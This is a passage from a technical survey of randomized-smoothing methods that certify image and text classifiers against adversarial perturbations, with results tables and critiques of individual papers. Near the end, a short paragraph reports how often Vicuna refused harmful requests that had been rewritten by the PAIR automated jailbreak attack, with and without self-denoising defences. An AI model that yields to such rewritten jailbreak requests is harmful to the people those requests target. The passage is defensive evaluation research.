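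Fine-tuning the denoiser is more practical for a cascade, because one denoiser works at every noise level, whereas fine-tuned classifiers may need a separate copy for each. At a single noise level of σ = 0.5, fine-tuning either one raised certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 about equally, from 31.0% to 32.5% for the denoiser and 32.4% for the classifier. Jeong and Shin also recommend the method for black-box classifiers such as commercial services. This seems too optimistic, because both losses, like the stability loss, require the classifier's weights or a substitute whose weights are available.

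Sharing models across noise levels also matters. When Jeong and Shin built cascades from networks trained separately on each noise level, clean accuracy was 70.7% with ordinary noise training and 57.6% with a training method that rewards consistent predictions. Both types of network had reached at least 84.9% on their own at σ = 0.25. Separately trained networks apparently disagree more often, and a single wrong majority at high noise is enough to make the cascade's answer wrong.

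### Predicting the noise level with a second smoothed network

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* drops the fixed order of noise levels. A network called the variance estimator predicts the best σ for the image from a short list, and a smoothed classifier then uses that σ. The theorem behind it has two conditions. Suppose the predicted noise level is the same for every input within a distance R_σ of the image x₀, and suppose the smoothed classifier with that noise level has a certified radius R_c at x₀. Then the system's label does not change within a distance of

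R = min( R_σ, R_c ).

In the proof, the estimator returns the same σ everywhere inside the smaller ball as it does at x₀. The system therefore behaves there like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level, and that classifier gives the same label throughout the ball. Outside the ball, the predicted σ can vary arbitrarily.

To obtain R_σ, the method treats the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooths the estimator as well:

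1. Add noise with standard deviation σ_e to many copies of the image, denoise them and let the estimator vote for one of the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
2. Run CERTIFY on these votes with error probability α/2. The result is a noise level and the radius R_σ.
3. Add noise at the chosen level to fresh copies of the image, denoise them and let the classifier vote for a label.
4. Run CERTIFY on these votes, also with error probability α/2, to obtain the label and the radius R_c.
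5. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

In the experiments, the estimator uses σ_e = 1.0, the largest value on the list. With σ_e = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, neither R_σ nor the final radius could exceed about 0.8.

Suppose the lower bound on the estimator's vote for "0.5" is 0.80, and the lower bound on the classifier's vote for "dog" at σ = 0.5 is 0.99. Then R_σ = 1.0 × 0.84 = 0.84 and R_c = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.84. An attacker who moves the image by 1.0 cannot change the label at σ = 0.5, but might make the estimator choose another noise level, where the certificate does not cover the label. If the estimator's bound rose to 0.95, R_σ would be 1.64 and the certified radius would be R_c, 1.16.

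A certificate is wrong only if at least one of the two CERTIFY runs has failed. Each run fails with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, even if the failures are related. The usual 99.9% statistical confidence level therefore still applies. Using α/2 instead of α for each run barely reduces the radius. For example, if 99% of 100,000 copies agree at σ = 1.0, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

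To train the estimator, the method first certifies every training image at each noise level with only 100 noisy copies. It converts the radii into soft labels, so that a choice that is nearly as good as the best one costs little:

weight of σ_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j).

If the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0, 1.6 and 0, the weights are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, and choosing the wrong σ reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weights are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. An additional loss makes the estimator's predictions agree across noisy copies, which enlarges R_σ. An optional last stage fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images at the noise levels that the estimator predicts.

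On CIFAR-10, all of this took about 20 hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card. On ImageNet, certifying the training images alone took 42 hours on 128 of these cards, which is a lot of computation for a method that starts from pretrained models. Tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that a fifth of the training images would have been enough.

### What adaptive noise gains and loses

All figures in the next table come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which tested each system on CIFAR-10 with the same diffusion model and 10,000 noisy copies.

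| CIFAR-10 system | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, σ = 0.25, untuned | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DDS, σ = 0.5, untuned | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DDS, σ = 1.0, untuned | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual smoothing, untuned | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
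| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline result is a 15.6% relative improvement over multi-scale smoothing at ε = 0.5, from 39.2% to 45.3% of images, or about six percentage points. The 20.0% gain at ε = 0.75 is also relative and amounts to less than six points. Multi-scale smoothing's clean accuracy is six points higher than that of the paper's method.

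Both methods do worse at ε = 0.5 than an untuned classifier at σ = 0.25, which certifies 57.0%. An untuned classifier at σ = 0.5 beats the fine-tuned dual system at every radius in the table up to 1.25. The dual system is ahead only at larger radii that σ = 0.5 cannot certify, and there it certifies 8.8% of images or fewer. Adaptive noise therefore makes sense for someone who cares about many radii at once, but for one particular ε it is better to choose the best σ and use it for every image.

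Two features of the dual method probably cause much of the loss. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of σ and the radius for the label, so an uncertain choice of σ shortens it even when the label is certain. The estimator also chooses σ from copies with noise σ_e = 1.0, even for images that should be assigned σ = 0.25 because heavy noise hides their content.

A shorter list of noise levels performs better over the range it covers. With only 0.25 and 0.5, the untuned dual system reached 78.4% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 48.4% at ε = 0.5 and 25.9% at ε = 1.0. Compared with σ = 0.5 alone, clean accuracy was five points higher and certified accuracy at these radii was one to three points lower, a much better trade-off than the three-level system's. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, to the three-level system lowered certified accuracy at every radius.

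On ImageNet, the classifier was BEiT-Large and the list contained only 0.5 and 1.0.

| ImageNet system | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, σ = 0.5, untuned | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| DDS, σ = 1.0, untuned | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, untuned | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
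| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing leads multi-scale smoothing in certified accuracy by 4.8 points at ε = 0.5 and 7.0 points at ε = 1.0, but at ε = 2.0 multi-scale smoothing leads by 25.2% to 17.0%. Dual smoothing cannot certify a radius of 2.0 for any image that its estimator assigns to σ = 0.5, and for the other images about 98% of the estimator's votes must agree. Multi-scale smoothing tries σ = 1.0 first on every image, which suits large radii. Here it matches the clean accuracy of σ = 0.5 and the certified accuracy of σ = 1.0 at ε = 2.0, but does worse at the radii in between. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 test images, so chance could move each by about four points.

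Certifying one input on an RTX 4090 took 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ and 22.6 seconds with dual smoothing, an increase of 60%. Multi-scale smoothing averaged 20.2 seconds, slightly less than dual smoothing, but its time for a particular image is harder to predict because it took 14.1, 28.1 or 42.2 seconds, depending on whether it stopped at the first, second or third noise level.

The dual theorem allows a different classifier for each noise level, so the estimator can also choose between existing models. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it chose between a classifier fine-tuned for σ = 0.25 and a network trained for large radii at σ = 1.0. This combination certified more images than one built from weaker models. Separately trained models should cause fewer problems here than in a cascade, because only the chosen model's predictions determine the label and no other model can stop the process with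 a wrong majority.

### Certifying the class confidence itself

The methods so far use confidence to choose a noise level or model, then certify only the label. A doctor or the designer of a driving system might also need to know that the stated confidence is safe from manipulation. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) object in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that counting votes discards the information about confidence.

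They average the class confidences over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The average for one class lies between 0 and 1, as a vote share does, so the worst-case argument of Cohen and colleagues applies to it almost unchanged. If the average is e, then after a change of length R it is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ ).

Since the confidences add up to 1, a class with an average confidence above one half must be the prediction. This basic bound is valid but very cautious, because it assumes a classifier whose confidence is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

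At σ = 0.5, one of the two earlier photographs has a confidence of 0.51 in "cat" on every copy and a radius of 1.91, and the other has a confidence of 0.99 on 60% of copies and a radius of 0.12. Their average confidences are 0.51 and about 0.60, so the basic bound certifies a radius of only 0.01 for the first and still 0.12 for the second.

Kumar and colleagues obtain a stronger bound by looking at how the confidences are distributed. They choose several levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n and compute, for each level s_j, a lower bound p_j on the share of copies with a confidence of at least s_j. Each of these shares behaves like a vote share, so the worst case for each is known. Adding them up gives

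average at the changed image ≥ s₁ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − R/σ ) + Σ_{j≥2} (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_j) − R/σ ).

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier gives "dog" a confidence of at least 0.6 on 99.9% of the noisy copies and at least 0.9 on 90% of them. Ignoring sampling error, the average confidence is at least 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.87. If the input changes by a length of 0.5, the lower bound on the average falls to 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.77. The basic bound, which uses only the average of 0.87, guarantees just 0.55. To certify that the average confidence stays above a chosen value, a program searches for the largest change length R at which the bound still exceeds that value.

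Kumar and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a network that gives the top class exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. Noise can reach every point in the input space, so no change to the image could alter the average, and the radius is infinite. In practice, the number of samples limits the radius. The estimates of all the p_j must hold at once, and the inequality used to ensure this allows an error of √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ) with m copies, or about 0.006 for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. At σ = 0.5, the average then provably stays above one half for changes up to about 0.58. The basic bound gives a radius of about 0.06, and counting votes would certify the label to a radius of 1.91. Averaging is therefore a poor way to get a large radius for the label and is worthwhile mainly when the confidence itself matters.

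They also certify the margin, which is the confidence in one class minus the highest confidence in any other. If the average margin stays above zero, the prediction cannot change, even when no class has an average confidence above one half. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the bound that uses the distribution gave clearly larger radii than the basic bound.

A lower bound protects an image that the system already accepts. If a hospital's program acts only on predictions with an average confidence above 0.8, the bound gives a minimum distance an attacker would have to move an accepted image to get it rejected. To stop an attacker from pushing a doubtful image over the threshold, the hospital would need an upper bound. Kumar and colleagues prove one of the same form, but their experiments use only the lower bound. Neither bound makes the confidence accurate. A network that is 99%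 sure of a wrong diagnosis on every noisy copy would still receive a strong certificate for that diagnosis.

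## Certifying zero-shot image models and language models

Fine-tuning on denoised images requires labelled images from the task, and someone who downloads a pretrained model often has none. Some models don't have a fixed set of classes, because the user supplies the labels as text. Denoised smoothing can still certify these models. A similar method works for language models, but the guarantee covers changes to a limited number of words rather than changes within a certain distance.

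### Classifiers built from a list of labels

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training on captioned images made the vectors of matching pairs similar. To build a classifier, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the program measures the cosine similarity s_c between the image vector and each sentence vector. The class confidences are

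P(c | image) = exp(τ s_c) / Σ_j exp(τ s_j),

where τ is a fixed scaling factor. With τ = 100, similarities of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "wolf" give "dog" a confidence of 0.993. This is zero-shot classification, because it needs no training images for the chosen classes.

For smoothing, the base classifier f includes the two networks, the list of labels and the wording of the sentences. The usual theorem covers this classifier, but only for that list. If the user adds "coyote" to the list, f changes and the program has to certify every image again.

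### A text-to-image model as the denoiser

DDS works best with a diffusion model trained on images like those in the task. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2024) uses a general image generator instead, so the user needs only the class names. Many such generators, including Stable Diffusion, denoise a compressed code of the image and cannot directly denoise pixels. Choi and colleagues therefore chose DeepFloyd-IF, whose diffusion models work on pixels. The first generates a small image and the others enlarge it.

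They use one of the enlarging models as the denoiser, reasoning that it should reconstruct what is already in an image rather than invent new content. This model takes two images, the noisy large one and an enlarged copy of the small one with some noise added. Denoised smoothing has no small image, so they use the same noisy copy for both inputs. They leave the text input empty because the label is unknown.

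The second input needs a correction because an enlarged small image has little fine detail, whereas the noisy copy has plenty. Choi and colleagues multiply the timestep for this input by 1.8, so that the model treats it as noisier than it is. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this raised clean accuracy from 28.8% to 42.0%. The method does need some data, since they chose the factor using a small set of ImageNet images, but they kept the same factor for all other datasets.

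The generator then supplies training images for two rounds of adaptation:

1. Generate one reference image for each class from its name.
2. Fine-tune the denoiser on these images. The loss is the usual squared error in the estimated noise plus 0.01 times the classifier's loss on the denoised image.
3. Freeze the denoiser and fine-tune the classifier on denoised reference images. Their labels are known because each image was generated from its label.

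Generating an image takes about two minutes on an A100 graphics card, so the 1,000 reference images for ImageNet take about 33 hours. The two rounds of fine-tuning take another 50 minutes on four cards. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies takes about four minutes.

### Results without task data

Choi and colleagues tested a small version of CLIP on 12 datasets, using about 500 images from each. Eight are common zero-shot benchmarks covering general objects, cars, food, pets, flowers, scenes and textures. Three are more specialised (crop diseases, satellite photographs and skin lesions), and the last is ImageNet. One baseline, which has no certificates, is a version of CLIP that Mao and colleagues fine-tuned on adversarial ImageNet images. The table gives averages over the eight common benchmarks.

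| System | Under attack, ε = 0.5 | Under attack, ε = 1.0 | Certified, ε = 0.5 | Certified, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.0% | 1.5% | none | none |
| CLIP, adversarial fine-tuning | 36.8% | 16.1% | none | none |
| Choi and colleagues | 53.7% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 31.4% |

The paper's headline figures are accuracies under attack, but even its certified accuracies are higher than the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy under attack on each of the eight datasets. Clean accuracy was 66.1% at the noise level used for ε = 0.5 and 59.8% at the level used for ε = 1.0, compared with 70.3% for CLIP without smoothing. The paper also lists higher clean accuracies of 69.6% and 68.5%, but these count an image as correct if the smoothed classifier abstained and a single run of the base classifier gave the right answer.

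The method does much worse on the specialised datasets. At ε = 0.5, it certified 11.0% of the satellite photographs, 5.8% of the skin lesions and 4.3% of the crop diseases. CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets is only between 21% and 43%, and the generator may not be able to depict a given crop disease accurately.

The ImageNet results show the effects of the denoiser and the two adaptations separately. All rows use the same CLIP model, whose clean accuracy is 58.2% without smoothing.

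| Denoiser and adaptation | Radius 0, σ = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | Radius 0, σ = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 25.0% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| DDS, diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 49.8% | 30.2% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Text-to-image model, no adaptation | 50.8% | 29.6% | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| Denoiser adapted | 52.2% | 31.8% | 44.0% | 19.4% |
| Denoiser and classifier adapted | 53.4% | 34.2% | 46.0% | 20.6% |

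Without adaptation, the general generator denoises about as well as the model trained on ImageNet. With both adaptations, it is four points ahead at ε = 0.5, which is about the margin of error for 500 images. The comparison also favours the new method because DDS received no fine-tuning, though its classifier could have been fine-tuned on the same generated images.

The gains from these adaptations vary by dataset. At ε = 1.0, adapting the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 27.0% to 40.8% on STL, a set of general objects, while adapting the classifier added only 0.4 points. On SUN, a set of scenes, the two steps added 2.0 and 3.2 points, respectively.

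Most of the benefit of adapting the denoiser seems to come from the classifier's loss rather than from learning what the images look like. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Choi and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.367 with the unadapted denoiser, 0.358 after adapting it without that loss, and 0.394 after adapting it with the loss. Salman and colleagues' stability loss had a similar advantage over squared error.

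The same procedure also works for ordinary classifiers. Adapting a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet raised its certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 from 27.4% to 34.0%, close to the 33.2% achieved by DDS.

### Learned prompts for medical images

Another approach adapts a frozen model to noise by training a few extra parameters instead of using a denoiser. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues) does this for CLIP-style models trained on medical images and their descriptions. It replaces the fixed words around the class name, such as "an image patch of", with a few trainable vectors and leaves the image and text encoders unchanged.

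In the few-shot version, training adjusts these vectors on noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class. The zero-shot version needs no labels. For each test image, it averages the predictions on 100 noisy copies and takes one training step to make that average more confident. The full method does both. One set of vectors serves several noise levels.

The table gives certified accuracy on KatherColon, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes, with a model called PLIP.

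| Method | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording, no denoiser | 38.2% | 20.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| DDS | 49.0% | 41.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| Few-shot prompts | 67.6% | 52.2% | 26.4% | 17.6% |
| Prompts tuned on the test image | 49.0% | 29.0% | 28.6% | 27.4% |
| Both | 81.0% | 74.8% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

The few-shot certificates are valid because training ends before certification and f stays fixed. They show that a handful of labelled images can replace a denoiser at small radii. Training takes 40 seconds, and certifying an image takes two seconds, compared with almost five minutes with DDS.

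The certificates in the last two rows are doubtful because the program tunes f on each image it receives, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the prompt. Systems that set σ from the input have a similar problem, since an attacker can change the noise level. The training step also rewards confident agreement between noisy copies, whether or not the label is right, which would raise the vote share and the calculated radius. This may explain why certified accuracy in the fourth row hardly falls between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5.

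Some results on chest X-rays are also no better than guessing. On a three-class pneumonia dataset, the zero-shot version scored between 33.2% and 33.4% at all radii from 0.25 to 0.75. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score about the same if the classes were equally common.

### Small adapters

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, train a small network beside a frozen one. Both receive the noisy image, the program adds their outputs, and a new final layer classifies the sum:

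F(x + η) = head( z(x + η) + a(x + η) ),

where z is the frozen network and a is the adapter. Training adjusts only a and the final layer, using labelled noisy images. For transformers, the adapter is a low-rank correction like LoRA. The certificate is the ordinary l2 one for F. The method requires access to the network's internals and a labelled training set, so it saves computation rather than data.

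On ImageNet, a large transformer with an adapter certified 75.4% of images at ε = 0.5, 65.1% at 1.0 and 36.7% at 2.0. DiffSmooth, which needs a diffusion model at test time, achieved similar results (77.2%, 63.2% and 37.6%).

An adapter trained at one noise level works poorly at others. One trained at σ = 0.25 labelled only 0.2% of noisy ImageNet images correctly at σ = 1.0. Combining three adapters on one frozen network raised this to 41.7%, compared with 46.0% for the adapter trained at σ = 1.0.

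The CIFAR-10 results are hard to believe and need independent confirmation. With a ViT-B/16, Deng and colleagues report 92.8% certified accuracy at ε = 1.0, while the other methods in their table reach between 32% and 38%. One possible explanation is image scale. This transformer usually takes images of 224×224 pixels, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. If Deng and colleagues enlarged each image before adding noise, a radius of 1.0 would correspond to only 0.14 on the original image, and the figures would not be comparable with the others. Enlargement is less likely to explain the lead of their ResNet-110, which reaches 65.1% at ε = 1.0 against 41.2% for the next best method, because that network normally takes CIFAR-10 images at their original size.

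All these certificates cover small changes in pixel values. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* instead certifies predictions against changes in properties such as shape, size and style, which it defines using text prompts.

### Certifying a number of changed words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so smoothing for text hides words at random. A language model performs poorly on a sentence full of gaps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, therefore use the language model itself as the denoiser:

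1. Replace a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with a mask symbol.
2. Ask the model to fill the gaps so that the sentence reads naturally.
3. Ask the same model to classify the completed sentence, for example as a positive or negative review.
4. Repeat with new random masks and take the majority label.

If most of the words are hidden, the program skips step 2 and deletes the mask symbols, because the model could no longer infer the meaning.

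The certificate states how many words an attacker can replace, with any other words, without changing the label. Suppose the text has L words, k of them stay visible in each copy, and the attacker changes d words. If the mask hides all the changed words, the masked text is exactly what it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore affect only the copies in which at least one changed word is visible. Their share is

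Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k),

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from L. In the worst case the winning label loses all of these votes, so the prediction is safe if p − Δ > 0.5.

If 80% of the words in a 20-word review are hidden, four stay visible. Δ, the share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible, is 0.20 for one changed word, so the label is certified if its vote share is above 0.70. For two changed words, Δ is 0.37 and the vote share must exceed 0.87. For three, Δ is 0.51, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Hiding 90% of the words would lower the requirement for three changes to 0.78, but the model would then have to judge the review from two words.

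The general formula is p − βΔ > 0.5. The factor β reflects that an attacker can only take away votes that the label had. Setting β = 1 is always safe. An earlier masking method approximates β by the vote share, which certifies more texts but replaces part of the proof with an estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues follow that method's certification procedure.

This guarantee doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, which shift the position of every later word. It can also be too strong. Changing "good" to "bad" in a short review should change the label, but a certificate for one changed word proves that the label stays the same.

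### What filling the gaps contributes

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested the method with Alpaca, a 2023 language model, on film reviews (SST-2) and on sorting news articles into four topics (AG News). They ran the certification on 100 texts from each dataset, with 500 masked copies per text. When the attacker could change up to 5% of the words, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than with masking alone on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These seem to be relative gains, like the other percentage gains in the paper.

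The model didn't fill in the hidden words in those two results. When the attacker could change up to 5% of the words, hiding 70% of the words worked best on SST-2 and hiding 80% worked best on AG News. The program deletes the mask symbols when 70% or more of the words are hidden. The model filled in words only at limits up to 4% on SST-2 and 2% on AG News, and a 4% limit doesn't let the attacker change even one word of a 20-word review. The certified gains therefore come mostly from giving the model a short list of words without mask symbols.

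Filling in the hidden words does help against actual attacks, for which Ji and colleagues hid only 5% of the words. Under an attack that misspells words, accuracy on SST-2 was 64.5% with self-denoising, 52.5% with masking alone and 52.0% for unprotected Alpaca. On AG News, the corresponding figures were 70.0%, 58.0% and 58.5%. Clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the unprotected model's on both tasks.

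In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that nobody checks whether the filled-in words preserve the meaning, and that calling a language model so many times is slow. Their method first shortens the text to its most important words, then replaces random words with synonyms from a dictionary. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. They report larger certified radii and less computation than earlier methods.

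It is less clear what these radii guarantee. They apply to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the original, where one changed word could alter which words are kept. Using synonyms also weakens the central step of the masking proof, because a synonym depends on the word it replaces, whereas a mask removes all trace of the attacker's word. Finally, the confidence bound requires independent draws, but the counted votes are no longer independent when the largest group is chosen after sampling.

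### From labels to open-ended answers

A chatbot's answer is a sequence of words, and noisy copies of an input rarely produce exactly the same sequence, so there is no majority answer to certify. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the answers into classes. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, keeps the text prompt fixed, and uses a second model to classify each answer. This model can label answers "harmful" or "harmless", match them to a robot's list of permitted actions, or group those with the same meaning.

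With a fixed judge and two labels, the vision-language model and the judge together form an ordinary base classifier. If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound on the share of answers judged harmless is 0.95, no change to the image smaller than 0.82 can turn the majority verdict to "harmful". This guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but it covers only the judge's verdicts, not whether the answers are actually harmless.

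To make a statement about the answers themselves, Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge errs at the same rate e in both directions. If q is the lower bound on the share judged harmless, the bound on the share that really is harmless becomes

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

When q is above one half, this p is never smaller than q, so they conclude that q is safe to use even if e is unknown, as long as e is below one half. This assumes that the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers. Suppose that only 45% of answers are harmless, and the judge passes 10% of the harmful ones but never rejects a harmless one. It then labels 50.5% of answers harmless, so the majority verdict is "harmless" even though most answers are harmful.

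Grouping answers by meaning raises a further problem, because the program uses the same samples to form the groups, pick the largest and estimate its share. Fixing the groups first and then drawing new samples, as CERTIFY does, would avoid this.

Seferis and colleagues also argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, which would be a large saving because the model must generate an answer for each sample. This can't hold for large radii, because going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to about 2.5σ.

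A certified verdict of "harmless" applies to the majority of answers over noisy versions of an image, so a single answer to the original image may still be harmful. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can rewrite the text prompt.

To test self-denoising against text attacks, Ji and colleagues measured how often Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, recognised and refused 50 harmful requests. PAIR, an automated attack, rewrote the requests and adapted to the defence. With self-denoising and 30% of the words hidden, Vicuna refused 68% of the requests, compared with 66% with masking alone and 28% without a defence. These results cover only one attack, limited to 20 attempts per request, and do not certify robustness.

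## Comparison with classifiers trained for noise from scratch

A classifier trained on noisy images from the start needs no denoiser. In published results, DDS and its fine-tuned versions outperform such classifiers on ImageNet, while noise-trained ensembles do better on CIFAR-10 at large radii. But the methods compared also differ in model size, training data and test procedure. When both use the same classifier network, DDS without fine-tuning does only about as well as the simplest kind of noise training.

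### How to train a classifier for noise

Gaussian augmentation, the method of Cohen and colleagues, adds fresh noise to every training image and keeps the label. For an image x with label y, it minimises

L = (1/m) Σ −log F_y(x + η_i), with η_1, …, η_m drawn from N(0, σ²I).

This loss is the same as the one for ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images, but with the denoiser removed. The network has to learn to handle the noise and recognise objects at the same time. Researchers usually train a separate network for each σ.

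SmoothAdv, from 2019, adds adversarial training. It attacks the smoothed classifier rather than the network alone, because a real attacker would face the smoothed classifier. Vote counts change in jumps and provide no useful gradient, so SmoothAdv uses the average class confidence over a few noisy copies instead. It changes the clean image step by step, within a fixed l2 distance, to lower the average confidence in the true label. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the altered image.

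MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, trains without the attack and aims to enlarge the certified radius directly. It replaces the vote shares in the radius formula with average class confidences, which training can adjust smoothly. With σ = 0.5 and average confidences of 0.90 for the right class and 0.08 for the runner-up, the estimated radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.41) = 0.67. The loss has one term that encourages correct classification and another that encourages a larger estimated radius, up to a limit. The radius term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already gets right.

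Consistency regularization penalises a network whose predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses it to train the variance estimator and writes the penalty as

λ · E[ KL( F̂(x) ‖ F(x + η) ) ] + μ · H( F̂(x) ),

where F̂(x) is the average prediction over the noisy copies, H is its entropy, and λ and μ are weights. If two copies give "dog" a confidence of 0.9 and 0.5 and "cat" the rest, the average is 0.7 and the first term is 0.12λ. If both copies give 0.7, it is zero. A network could also make the first term zero by giving every image the same vague prediction, and the entropy term discourages this. The method needs no adversarial search, which keeps training fast.

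SmoothMix tries to correct overconfidence. It searches for an adversarial example against the smoothed classifier and creates images partway between the original and that example. It then trains the network to be less confident on mixed images that lie further from the original, which discourages confidence in a wrong label close to a training image.

Boosting, from the group that built ACES, averages the outputs of several noise-trained networks on each noisy copy of an image and counts the top class of the average as one vote, which makes the votes steadier. Suppose one network's score for the right class minus its score for the main rival follows a bell curve over the noisy copies, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The right class then gets 84% of the votes, for a radius of 1.0σ. With ten such networks whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation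 of the average falls to √0.55, or 0.74. The vote share rises to 91% and the radius to 1.35σ. Because the benefit depends on the networks making different mistakes, DRT (diversity-regularized training) trains them together, with extra loss terms that reward large confidence margins and different reactions to small changes in the input.

### The published figures

Jang et al. and Carlini et al. collected most of the figures in the next two tables from the original papers. Each entry is the best certified accuracy they list across σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a dash means they list no figure.

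| CIFAR-10 | Outside data | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | No | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| SmoothAdv | No | 73.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% |
| SmoothAdv | Yes | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.6% | – |
| MACER | No | 71.0% | 59.0% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistency | No | 68.8% | 58.1% | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| SmoothMix | No | 67.9% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Boosting (ensemble) | No | 70.6% | 60.4% | 38.8% | 30.4% |
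| DRT (ensemble) | No | 70.4% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.4% |
| DDS, untuned ViT | Yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% | – |
| FT-CADIS, ViT | Yes | 80.3% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 23.5% |

| ImageNet | Outside data | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | No | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 15.0% |
| SmoothAdv | No | 56.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| MACER | No | 57.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
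| Consistency | No | 50.0% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| SmoothMix | No | 50.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| Boosting (ensemble) | No | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| DRT (ensemble) | No | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% |
| DDS, untuned BEiT-Large | Yes | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | – |
| FT-CADIS, ViT-B/16 | Yes | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS clearly leads at small radii and matches DRT at ε = 1.0. At ε = 1.5, both ensembles certify 30.4%, compared with 23.5% for FT-CADIS at σ = 0.5. Jang and colleagues' detailed results also report 24.2% for FT-CADIS at σ = 1.0, which reduces the gap to about six points.

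On ImageNet, FT-CADIS leads DRT by nine points at ε = 2.0, too large a gap to be due to sampling error. At ε = 2.5 it leads by only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

In the tables of Carlini and colleagues, untuned DDS has a large lead over the best noise-trained methods on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 and 1.0. It trails DRT on ImageNet at ε = 1.5 and 2.0, and SmoothAdv with outside data on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, but by less than two points each time, which is roughly a tie. These results do not quite support the paper's claim that DDS beats every earlier certified defence up to ε = 2 on ImageNet and up to ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

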